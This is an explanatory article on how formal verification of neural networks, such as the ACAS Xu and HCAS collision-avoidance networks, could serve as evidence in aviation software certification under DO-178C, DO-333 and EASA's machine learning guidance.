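# Using formal verification to certify AI components in safety-critical systems

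## What certification asks of software, and what a proof about a neural network says

Formal verification is mathematical proof, usually produced by software, that a system satisfies a precisely stated property for all inputs in a defined set. Certification is the official finding by an authority, or by a body acting for it, that a product meets the safety requirements that apply to it. In 2011, the standards body RTCA issued a supplement to its standard for airborne software that gave engineers a recognised way to use formal methods in certifying conventional aircraft programs. Neural networks are harder to fit into this process because certification developed around programs that people write line by line from requirements. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a training procedure has adjusted to match data.

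Aviation has documented its rules and trials for machine learning in more detail than the car, medical or rail industries have, so it makes sense to learn its procedure first.

### Applicants, authorities and standards bodies

The company seeking approval for an aircraft or a piece of equipment is called the applicant. It does the engineering, gathers the evidence and must show that the product complies. The authority, which is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe, writes the regulations and judges the evidence. Regulations give little detail on how to build software, so standards bodies provide it. RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE convened the international committee that wrote DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C.

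A standard of this kind has no legal force by itself. It carries weight when an authority recognises it as a means of compliance, a method the authority accepts for showing that a requirement is met. The FAA recognised DO-178C in an advisory circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which describes the standard as "an acceptable means, but not the only means". EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) uses the same words. An applicant in Europe may use another method, but must show that it meets the regulations and gives an equivalent level of software safety, and must then get EASA's approval for that particular product. These requirements apply to anyone with an unusual kind of evidence, such as a proof about a neural network.

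### From a hazard to a tested line of code

The FAA's guidance on system safety for transport airplanes, *AC 25.1309-1B*, sorts failure conditions into five classes by the severity of their effects and sets a tolerable frequency for each. The class also determines the design assurance level (DAL), aviation's A-to-E scale of development rigour. The table shows the classes, frequencies and DALs, along with the test coverage that DO-178C requires at each level, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists it.

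| Failure condition | Typical effect | Tolerable probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude | Level | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ or less | A | Modified condition/decision |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less | B | Decision |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | 10⁻⁵ or less | C | Statement |
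| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | 10⁻³ or less | D | None |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E | None |

The probabilities suit hardware better than software. A coding mistake does not wear out or break at random, so a rate per hour describes it badly. The FAA classes such mistakes as errors rather than failures, and for errors it asks for development assurance. This is planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected mistakes in the requirements, design and implementation. The levels set how much of this work the applicant must do.

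Suppose the safety assessment finds that a wrong steering advisory could cause a collision. The applicant writes a requirement for the system, derives software requirements from it, designs the software and writes the code. The applicant must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Testers then write tests from the requirements and afterwards measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised.

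Suppose a few lines of code issue a warning if an intruder is near and approaching. Statement coverage requires a test in which the warning instruction runs. Decision coverage also requires a test in which the warning stays off. Modified condition/decision coverage, the level A criterion, requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself. Three cases are enough: near and approaching, near but not approaching, and approaching but not near. Coverage is worth measuring because any code that the requirements-based tests don't run may be code that nobody asked for. Otherwise, a test or a requirement is missing.

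To complete the process, the applicant must satisfy every objective that DO-178C sets for the assigned level. The applicant explains its approach in a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, submits a specified set of documents, and makes the remaining records available to the FAA on request.

### A network in place of a table

Much of the research on proofs about neural networks for aircraft uses one example, the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. It is the planned successor to TCAS II, the system on airliners that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The designers of ACAS X modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a situation that develops partly by chance and partly in response to chosen actions. They used the model to compute in advance a table of scores for every possible advisory in every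 encounter state. In flight, the system looks up the current state in the table and issues the advisory with the highest score.

The table's size is a problem. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw output of the computation at hundreds of gigabytes. The horizontal table for ACAS Xu, the variant for uncrewed aircraft, still exceeds 2 GB after being shrunk by a factor of about 180, while a recent flight management computer from GE Aerospace has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table, since a network stores a formula instead of the entries.

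Christensen and colleagues work with HCAS, an open-source simplification of the horizontal system. It has five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. It uses 40 networks, one for each combination of eight values of the time to closest approach and five possible previous advisories. Each network takes the distance to the intruder, its bearing and its relative heading, and returns a score for each advisory. Each network replaces a table of 268,960 scores, five for each of 53,792 grid points. A network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons, a size within the range they recommend, has 10,655 parameters.

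The arithmetic inside such a network is simple. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant (the bias), and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A layer is a row of neurons that share the same inputs, and each layer feeds the next. With two hidden layers the network computes

f(x) = W₃ · ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

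where x is the list of inputs, the W's are matrices of weights and the b's are lists of biases. Training starts from arbitrary weights and changes them little by little until f(x) agrees with the examples as closely as it can. The agreement is seldom perfect. In the configurations that Christensen and colleagues favour, the networks reproduce at least 97% of the table, and a small backup table has to hold the entries they get wrong. A wrong entry here could turn an aircraft towards the intruder.

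### Why the usual path fits a trained network badly

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, list requirements as the first difficulty. Conventional software implements "shall" statements. A network's behaviour emerges from its training data, and people often use machine learning because they cannot write such statements. Nobody, for example, has a usable definition of a runway in terms of pixel values. The collision-avoidance network is an exception because the table supplies the right answer at every grid point, so Christensen and colleagues can require the system to agree with it everywhere on the grid. Most networks that manufacturers would like to fly have no such table.

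Traceability fails for a different reason, even in the lucky case. An auditor can ask which requirement a line of conventional code implements, but that question has no answer for one weight out of 10,655, because every weight contributes a little to many outputs. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes the gap to the missing low-level design, since only a training process and its weights lie between the requirements and the running program, and the requirements specify neither. The paper also lists unrepeatable outputs as an obstacle, but this applies to systems that pick their output by random sampling, as chatbots commonly do. Tests on a ReLU network with fixed weights can be repeated because the network is an ordinary mathematical function.

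Structural coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but it is no longer useful. The code that runs a network is a short set of loops that multiply, add and take a maximum, and every neuron takes part in every computation. One test case can therefore reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. Stricter criteria hardly help. If the programmer writes the ReLU as a branch ("if the sum is negative, return zero"), decision coverage needs both outcomes of the branch, and a single input supplies them as soon as one neuron has a negative sum and another a positive one. A network with scrambled weights would also reach 100%. Unwanted behaviour in conventional code can show up as lines that no test reached, but in a network it comes from the values of the weights, which structural coverage does not measure.

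The standards bodies reached a similar view fairly early. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a joint project with EUROCAE, reviewed existing aerospace standards for compatibility with machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary, it concluded that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own.

### The W-shaped process

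Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements, design and code going down the left side and the matching checks coming up the right. In 2020 EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, proposed a second V for the learning itself, which turns the drawing into a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, go through the steps:

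1. Requirements management: the applicant assigns system requirements to the machine learning component, much as in any aircraft project.
2. Data management: it builds the data sets that the requirements call for, which may mean collecting, labelling and processing data.
3. Learning process management: before any training, it settles the performance metrics, the candidate network designs, the rule for choosing among them and the training environment.
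4. Model training: it trains and compares candidates until one model comes out best.
5. Learning process verification: it evaluates that one model on test data kept out of training, estimates how it will perform on unseen inputs, and passes the failure cases to the safety assessment.
6. Model implementation: it converts the model to run on the aircraft's own hardware and software.
7. Inference model verification and integration: it checks running time and memory use, and whether the performance of the trained model survived the conversion.
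8. Independent data and learning verification: it confirms that the data matched the requirements and that the team used them correctly throughout.
9. Requirements verification: it checks the finished component against the requirements from step 1.

Steps 1 to 4 go down the first stroke of the W, step 5 is the peak in the middle, step 6 is the second low point, and the remaining steps go back up. A proof about the trained network fits naturally at step 5, but a claim about the software in the aircraft has to hold at step 7, after the conversion.

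EASA built its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, 2024) around this process and attached objectives to the steps. At the requirements stage, the applicant must define the operational design domain (ODD) as a set of parameters with ranges. The ODD states the conditions under which the component should work, and subject-matter experts should review whether the parameters and ranges are correct and complete. EASA also expects three separate and independent data sets for training, validation and testing. In the collision-avoidance example, Christensen and colleagues instead use the entire table for all three, arguing that the network has to memorise a finite and fully known function and never has to generalise from a sample. Their argument seems right for points on the grid, but it would not carry over to a camera system.

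All of this assumes that the model no longer changes. EASA limits Issue 02 to models "frozen" at the time of approval and excludes online learning, in which the weights keep changing in service. The FAA similarly distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI and, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report, will begin with learned AI. Formal verification nearly requires this restriction, because a proof covers one function f with one set of weights, and an update produces a different function that has not yet been verified. A model can be frozen however it was trained. This includes networks trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward, which EASA covers in Proposed Issue 03, since put out for consultation.

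### What a proof covers, and what it leaves open

A property is a precise statement that relates a component's inputs to its permitted outputs. For a network f, the usual form is:

for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y

X is a set of inputs and Y is a set of permitted outputs. For one of the HCAS networks, X might contain every encounter in which the intruder is between 1,000 and 5,000 feet away, within five degrees of dead ahead, and flying nearly the opposite heading. Y might contain every list of five scores in which "clear of conflict" is not the highest. If the property holds, the network never advises "clear of conflict" in any of these head-on encounters.

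The statement covers every point in X. There are infinitely many, so no finite number of tests can check them all. A proof can, because each neuron in a ReLU network is either active or inactive, which leaves finitely many cases. For example, the two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has an output between 0 and 1 for every real number x. If x is negative, both neurons return zero and f(x) = 0. If x is between 0 and 1, only the first is active and f(x) = x. If x is larger than 1, both are active and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. These three cases cover every real number. Real networks have far too many cases to work through by hand, so a program called a verifier does it, with the help of shortcuts.

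This is also why proof is still useful when there is a finite table to check against. Christensen and colleagues compare their networks with the table at every grid point, but real encounters fall between grid points. They distinguish their point-by-point check from earlier work in which a verifier covered whole continuous regions.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. Soundness matters more for certification, because an unsound verifier can lead to a false claim in the safety file, whereas a sound but incomplete one sometimes returns "unknown", which delays the applicant or forces a weaker claim.

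Even a flawless proof from a sound verifier leaves three questions that must be answered with other evidence. One is whether X matches real operating conditions. HCAS holds both aircraft at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, whereas the standards for the real system allow ground speeds up to 600 knots, so a theorem about HCAS gives no assurance about a faster intruder. The operating concept also assumes that every aircraft broadcasts its position, so an aircraft with a dead transmitter never becomes an input.

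The value of a proof also depends on the choice of Y. A network that always answers "strong left", even when the intruder is on the left, satisfies the head-on property above. Adding properties rules out more of these bad networks, but somebody still has to judge whether the list is long enough. Requiring full agreement with the table avoids that judgement, but then the proof relies on the table and on its designers' assumptions about pilots and intruders.

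Finally, the function f in the theorem may differ from the one that runs in the aircraft. Developers train the model on powerful machines, with tools that may not suit avionics, and then run it on constrained embedded hardware, where Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that small discrepancies can arise. Verifiers often use exact real numbers, while the deployed code rounds. The theorem also doesn't cover the software around the network. In HCAS, that software has to choose the right one of the forty networks, feed it correctly scaled inputs and pick the highest score. The joint EUROCAE and SAE committee that is drafting a machine learning standard for aviation has encountered the same difficulty. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft says that engineers cannot verify the match between the trained and the implemented model on an isolated software or hardware item, and have to assess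 it after integration.

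## Why proofs about neural networks rarely enter a certification file

Authorities have accepted proofs in place of some software tests since at least the development of the Airbus A380. Those proofs concerned conventional code, and Airbus had written requirements, an objective to satisfy, a tool the authorities trusted and a reason to spend the money. Most published proofs about neural networks lack most of these.

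### How proof replaced unit tests at Airbus

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets an applicant use proof for a few objectives or as the main evidence for many. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013), written with engineers from Airbus and elsewhere, explains how this works. Structural coverage was hard to adapt because a proof doesn't run any code, so DO-333 replaces it with four other activities.

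Suppose a function limits a command to 25 degrees either way. Its requirement has three cases: below −25 it returns −25, above 25 it returns 25, and in between it returns the command unchanged. A proof tool can show that the code does this for every input. The applicant must then:

- justify each assumption behind the proof, such as the range of values a sensor can send
- show that the requirement gives an output for every input, which here means that the three cases leave no gaps and don't overlap
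- show that the output depends only on the data the design allows, here the command
- look for code that matches no requirement, by review or by some other analysis that is not formal

Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that, in the second activity, a tool can check that the stated cases cover all inputs but can't detect whether the engineers forgot a requirement.

In an ordinary unit test, an engineer runs one function on chosen inputs and compares the results with the function's low-level requirements. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues) describes unit proof, the name Airbus gives to the method it has used instead since 2002. An engineer writes the low-level requirements in formal logic during detailed design. Once a programmer has written the function in C, a tool called Caveat tries to prove that the code meets the requirements. The proof is generally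 not automatic, so the engineer may have to guide it step by step. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017) presents later work with industry to automate such proofs.

According to Moy and Ledinot, unit proof replaced some of the testing for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Airbus writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so it still tests the integrated software against them. It also analyses the compiler's output separately, since a proof about C code doesn't cover mistakes the compiler may have added.

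When Airbus began, DO-333 did not yet exist, and DO-178B, the edition then in force, mentioned formal methods only as an "alternative method". Airbus got certification credit on the A380, meaning the authorities accepted the proofs as satisfying a required objective. Persuading them was apparently "not a trivial matter", according to HCSS's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of conference slides. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems reports that DO-333 now documents the case.

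Several things made it easier to persuade the authorities. In Airbus's software design, each C function had its own low-level requirements, so engineers already knew what to prove. Proof was a new way to meet an existing DO-178B objective, that the executable code complies with those requirements, and the authorities could compare proof with the unit tests they knew. Airbus had also qualified Caveat, which means it had shown that engineers could rely on the tool's output for this purpose.

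Moy and Ledinot say that unit proof also takes less work overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can easily repeat the proofs when the software changes. They give no figure for Airbus, but they do give one for Dassault-Aviation, which experimented with formal tools to check that its flight control software handles abnormal inputs. A specialist needed about a month to set up the analysis, which then saved roughly one person-month per software release, so there was no net saving on a single release. These are the companies' own estimates, but Airbus's use of unit proof on three aircraft programmes suggests that it found the method worthwhile.

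Engineers who wanted certification credit for proofs also took part in writing the industry's rules for granting it. *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* (Randimbivololona, Souyris et al., 1999) reported an early experiment with Caveat by a team from the aircraft maker and the French research agency CEA. Jean Souyris was still working on the method at Airbus ten years later. His colleague Hervé Delseny belonged to the working group that revised DO-178, and Emmanuel Ledinot represented Dassault in its formal methods group.

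### Properties chosen to test verifiers

Research on neural network verification has a different focus. Its best-known common test is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a family of related instances. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools and thirty benchmarks, which contain 3,618 instances in total. The teams that enter tools vote on the benchmarks, and any benchmark that at least half the teams support goes into the regular track.

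The benchmark descriptions show what the benchmarks are for. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 22 of that year's 25 benchmarks. Members of the competing teams helped propose 12 of the 22, and a manufacturer, Collins Aerospace, proposed one. The table compares six of the 22.

| Benchmark | Network | What the verifier must decide | How the proposers chose the property |
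|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each | Whether ten properties of the advisories hold | Researchers wrote them for this system |
| Collins RUL | Three networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component | Whether the estimate is stable, moves in the right direction and stays in an expected range | Random test points for the first two; set input ranges for the third |
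| MetaRoom | Classifiers of indoor objects | Whether the label survives a tiny camera movement, for example 0.01 mm | Small movements around a known camera position |
| ViT | Two small image classifiers with about 60% accuracy | Whether the label survives a change of 1/255 in pixel values | Test images left after removing easy cases |
| TLL Verify Bench | Randomly generated networks | Whether the output stays on one side of a number | A random number and a random direction |
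| SAT ReLU | Networks that encode logic formulas | Whether a formula has a solution | Random formulas with known answers |

These are sensible choices for comparing verifiers. SAT ReLU can expose a buggy tool because the correct answers are known in advance. The ViT benchmark leaves out instances that a basic method could already prove, since they wouldn't separate a good tool from a mediocre one. In certification, however, the hazard analysis determines the property, and the applicant has to prove it however hard that is. The random number in TLL Verify Bench didn't come from a hazard analysis. The camera movement in MetaRoom is smaller than the vibration expected on almost any moving robot, so even a successful proof would provide little evidence about how the classifier behaves in use.

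Many of the networks are also unlikely to go into a product. The ViT benchmark uses models with fewer layers because full-sized ones were too hard to verify. For the same reason, the benchmark based on YOLO, a family of networks that locate objects in images, replaces the main part of the network with a much smaller one. Another benchmark covers networks that manage database indexes. The original design used several small networks in a tree, which verifiers handled badly, so the benchmark uses one larger network trained to replace them. An applicant could also change its network to suit the verifier, and might be wise to, but it would then have to fly the changed network.

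Six of the thirty benchmarks in 2026 are linked to aviation. Three are built around ACAS Xu, two come from Collins, and one involves steering an aircraft along a taxiway. Together they contain 414 instances, about 11% of the total, while a single benchmark on classifying sentences has 1,080.

Collins's remaining-life benchmark comes closest to an industrial case. The company proposed it to bring the verification community and the aerospace industry into closer contact. Its range properties resemble requirements, because they state that the estimate must stay within set limits when the inputs do. But a script generates the stability properties around points picked at random from the test data. A proof of one such property covers the neighbourhood of one point, and an applicant would still have to explain why a few dozen neighbourhoods are enough.

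### A portable file and a competition tool

VNN-COMP supplies every network in ONNX, a common file format for exchanging trained models between programs, so all the verifiers can read the same file. The resulting proof is therefore about the exported model, not the software in the aircraft. Airbus closed a similar gap, between its C code and the compiled program, by analysing the compiler's output. The competition has no such step and no reason to add one, because its networks are not being installed in an aircraft.

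The tools vary a lot. Ladner and colleagues reproduce each team's description of its own VNN-COMP entry. One team calls its verifier a work in progress and says a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. SobolBox, which samples a network's behaviour and then searches for extremes, sometimes reports that a property holds when it has only failed to find a violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". VNN-COMP accepts such a tool and deducts points for wrong answers, but Moy and Ledinot point out that DO-178C does not allow unsound tools.

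The second-placed tool in 2026, vibecheck, was built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Its high ranking suggests that it usually gives the right answer, which is enough for some purposes. But tool qualification, which Caveat went through, requires more than a good score, and it is hard to see what records a developer could produce for code written this way.

Some verifiers entered in the competition are also intended for use outside it. α,β-CROWN, the winner in both 2025 and 2026, has a separate competition version, and its developers recommend the main version for everything else. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* (2026) shows customers how to prove the ACAS Xu properties with a commercial toolbox, as one step in a longer example that ends with deployment. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), by a Collins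 engineer, includes several competition tools in a list of methods for building trustworthy networks. Industry can therefore adopt competition tools, but there is no maintained version with the evidence that qualification needs. A supplier would have to pay for that version before knowing whether any authority will accept the proofs.

### Nothing yet for a proof to earn

Airbus could drop its unit tests because the proofs met the same objective. An applicant with a proof about a neural network can't make an equivalent substitution. The activities in DO-333 don't help much because they were designed for source code. Most networks have no complete requirements to check, and the few loops that run them contain no stray code to find. Checking which inputs affect which outputs is pointless because every input to a network usually affects every output.

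EUROCAE and SAE are drafting a machine learning standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that will set new objectives. In *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, the abstract of a 2026 conference keynote, Kirov describes the standard as still in development and expects formal methods to "play a large role". Collins and EASA have already studied that possible role in ForMuLA, a joint project that finished in 2023. According to Cofer, the team matched formal methods to EASA's objectives for learning assurance and tried them on the remaining-life networks, checking stability, robustness and whether the estimate moves in the right direction.

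ForMuLA presents formal methods as an "anticipated" means of compliance, which is useful to a company planning several years ahead. But a project manager deciding this year whether to pay for a proof will want to know which tests the proof would make unnecessary, and there seems to be no published rule on this.

The Airbus precedent suggests that the missing rule is a serious obstacle but perhaps not an insurmountable one. Airbus got certification credit for formal methods under a standard that barely mentioned them. But it had an aircraft to certify and could show the authorities both an old method and a cheaper new one. A company with a neural network has to argue about the objective as well as the method.

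Even a lenient rule would probably give a proof only partial credit. Christensen and colleagues cite a systematic review of certification methods for safety-critical machine learning that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal verification, monitoring during operation and restrictions on the system's architecture each satisfy only some of the objectives. An applicant who pays for a proof must therefore also pay for other evidence, which makes a saving like Airbus's harder to achieve.

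These problems are slower to fix because researchers and certification engineers work separately. The 2026 competition report has nine authors, who work at universities, at CEA and at a software company's research laboratory. None of them works for an aircraft manufacturer or an authority. Author lists are weak evidence of separation, since people also meet at conferences and in working groups, and Collins has clearly tried to connect the two groups through its benchmarks and ForMuLA. In the Airbus work, by contrast, the people proving properties of the software also had to get the aircraft approved, so they had every reason to choose properties that the authorities cared about.

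### Whether scale explains it

A simpler explanation for the missing proofs is that useful networks are too big. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that exact verification becomes unworkable beyond a few thousand neurons, and that it needs full access to the network's weights, which suppliers of commercial models usually keep to themselves. The paper recommends statistical estimates of the failure rate instead.

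Access to the weights is a smaller problem in aviation than in the settings that concern Levy and Perl. A manufacturer that trains its own network has the weights, and one that buys a network can require access in the contract. Network size is a problem for systems that work from camera images, but it is probably not the whole problem, because proofs about small networks rarely appear in certification files either.

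Formal verification can handle small networks. Researchers long ago proved properties of the early ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each. Christensen and colleagues recount that one team also compared a network with the original collision-avoidance table. The team divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network's possible advisories in each box agreed with the table. Where the verifiers couldn't confirm agreement, the system would use the table. The check used only one value of the time to closest approach and fixed speeds for both aircraft, so it was far from covering the full system. Later work nevertheless set out a complete certification argument for this design, linking the proofs to objectives in the planned EUROCAE and SAE standard.

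Cofer describes another case, in which he and two co-authors applied the Marabou verifier to a collision-avoidance network built by Boeing. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which is the kind of discovery an authority should value.

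Yet no authority appears to have given certification credit for any of these proofs, or for one about any other neural network. This suggests that scale is not the only obstacle, but the evidence is weaker than it may seem, because an authority can only give credit to an applicant who asks for it. The ACAS Xu networks were research prototypes, and there is no sign that anyone submitted them for approval.

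Scale may help to explain why proofs about neural networks rarely enter a certification file, because the networks that are easiest to verify are the ones manufacturers need least. Cofer observes that for functions with a simple operating domain, engineers usually have alternatives to machine learning and use a network only to save memory or computing time. Few companies will take on a novel certification argument for those savings. The case for a network is much stronger in vision, where conventional software does poorly, but vision networks are the hardest to verify.

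Low criticality has a similar effect. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have fitted machine learning into conventional development assurance for selected applications up to DAL C, including one that recognises runway signs. At DAL D, Cofer would treat the network largely as a black box and rely on tests against its requirements, plus some information about its data and design. Cautious manufacturers will start with functions like these, and nobody requires a proof at that level, so producing one is an extra expense.

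Cofer gives two reasons why perception is hard to verify, network size and requirements. Faster verifiers and more computing power would help only with the first.

Cofer suggests starting with simple networks, those with a few well-defined numerical inputs, and allowing them at any level up to DAL A. The applicant would have to follow a full learning assurance process and justify the absence of unintended behaviour, using formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data. A proof about a small network would then have an objective to satisfy, and the applicant could weigh its cost against that of the dense testing it would replace.

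## What safety standards and the EU AI Act require of AI components, and what they omit

EASA's concept paper (Issue 02) probably has the most detailed objectives that a proof about a neural network could satisfy, and it names formal methods as one possible way to meet some of them. But it leaves applicants to decide what to prove and how strong the result must be. The standards for cars, industrial machinery, trains and medical devices leave much the same decisions open.

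### EASA's objectives for a trained model

EASA presents Issue 02, which is not law, as an early view of what it may expect, and warns that following it does not guarantee approval. EASA can still apply the objectives to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the applicant will handle something the existing rules don't cover. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA has already done this with the first few applications.

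The objectives for the learning process have the prefix LM. The applicant describes the network's architecture (LM-01), sets requirements for training (LM-02), and qualifies the training environment if it wants credit for that environment (LM-03). It documents the training results (LM-05) and the effect of later changes, such as removing weights or storing them with fewer digits (LM-06). It must also show that training is reproducible (LM-07). After training, it checks the model's errors (LM-08), measures performance on the test data (LM-09), verifies the model against its requirements (LM-10) and writes a final description (LM-15). LM-04 and LM-11 to LM-14 cover generalisation, stability and robustness, where a proof seems most likely to help.

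LM-02 strongly affects how useful a proof is. It calls for stability and robustness metrics with acceptable levels, which EASA leaves the applicant to define. Its main advice is that the disturbances used to measure stability should be representative of the operational design domain (ODD). An engineer could take an altimeter's noise figure from its data sheet, but it is much harder to determine how large a change in pixel values represents light fog.

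**Generalisation.** A model generalises well if it performs about as well on new inputs as on its training data. LM-04 requires a quantified bound on the difference, and LM-14 requires the applicant to check the bound with test data. If E_in is the error on the training data and E_out is the expected error in operation, the generalisation gap is

G = |E_out − E_in|

A bound has the form P(G < ε) > 1 − δ. In words, the gap is smaller than a tolerance ε unless the training sample was unlucky, which has a probability of less than δ. EASA gives an example from statistical learning theory:

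G < √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of models is. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can sort into two classes in every possible way.

A network the size of the HCAS one has 10,655 parameters, and setting d to the same number is a fairly generous assumption. With 53,792 randomly drawn examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.68, so the error rate in operation could be 68 percentage points worse than in training, which is useless as a guarantee. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 1.3 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

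It therefore also allows bounds based on testing, which don't depend on the model's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 independent test inputs are enough to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. This is practical, but aviation safety assessments deal with much smaller frequencies. To show with the same confidence that a network errs on fewer than one input in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 correct answers in a row. Even that error rate could mean an error about every 28 flight hours for a network that runs once a second, since it produces 3,600 answers an hour.

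Most proofs don't help with LM-04 because they don't bound a network's average error. A collision-avoidance network can satisfy the head-on property and still give poor advice in other encounters. A proof that limited the error everywhere in the ODD would bound the average without sampling, but it would need a precise definition of the correct output, which few networks have.

EASA uses the word "stability" for two different qualities. LM-11 covers the stability of the learning algorithm, meaning whether training would still produce a similar model if a few examples were replaced or mislabelled, or if it started from different random weights. A proof about one frozen network doesn't show whether the algorithm is stable in this sense.

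LM-12 concerns the trained model. Small fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, should not change the output too much. A natural way to write this is

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ whenever |x′ − x| ≤ ε

where δ is now the permitted change in the output and ε is the size of the disturbance. Verifiers are good at proving such statements for a given x. However, EASA wants the applicant to verify stability throughout the ODD, including rare situations.

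LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions. EASA expects test cases with, for example, snow or fog, inputs from outside the ODD, and adversarial inputs, which are chosen to make the model fail. It calls formal methods promising here but says they appear to work only for local evaluations. Its one example uses an optimisation tool to search for adversarial inputs and then retrains the model on them. This is a sensible use of a verifier, but finding faults this way doesn't prove that none remain.

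EASA's description of formal methods as local was a little too pessimistic for small networks even in 2024, because verifiers had already checked properties across whole regions of the ACAS Xu input space. The description still seems right for camera images.

Covering the whole ODD with data is also hard. EASA suggests dividing the range of each operating parameter into intervals, which splits the input space into boxes, and counting the data points in each box. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls providing the evidence of completeness that EASA wants a significant engineering hurdle when there are many parameters. With ten intervals each, three parameters give 1,000 boxes and ten parameters give ten billion. A proof can cover every point in a box, while data samples only a few, but the number of boxes limits both methods.

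EASA gives formal methods a more definite role after training. IMP-06 requires the applicant to verify that converting the model for the aircraft preserves its properties. EASA expects this to need "specific verification methods" and gives formal methods as its example. The applicant must first list the properties that should be preserved, so any property it proved during training would belong on the list. Further objectives require the applicant to repeat the performance, stability and robustness checks on the converted model.

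Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying that it will initially accept only applications whose machine learning constituents contain no items at level A or B, the most critical levels. Cofer's proposal to allow simple networks up to level A therefore goes beyond what EASA will accept for now.

### Proposed rules, and the wait for an approval

EASA is turning the concept paper into rules through task RMT.0742. It published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that would apply across aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes them as general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. They cover systems that assist people (EASA's Level 1) or work cooperatively with them (Level 2).

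A follow-up proposal will connect these general rules to the existing regulations for each part of aviation, as EASA told the trade publisher Halldale in *Navigating the Runway*. EASA's terms of reference for the task include regulations on aircrew, air traffic control, aerodromes, drone traffic and information security, along with all the related certification specifications. When EASA announced the first consultation, it planned to publish the follow-up in 2026, according to *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, by the news site Unmanned Airspace. The follow-up had not appeared by 10 September 2026, and Ryan reported that EASA had yet to publish its responses to the comments on NPA 2025-07, whose comment period had closed in March.

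EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and facts. It also covers Level 3, or "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. An applicant at this level therefore can't assume that a pilot will be there to take over when the conditions behind a proof no longer hold.

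No approval of a neural network under the new objectives seems to be public yet. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's September 2026 account of its recent work lists only papers, proposals and research projects. This is only weak evidence that no approval exists, because EASA could easily approve a single piece of equipment without announcing it.

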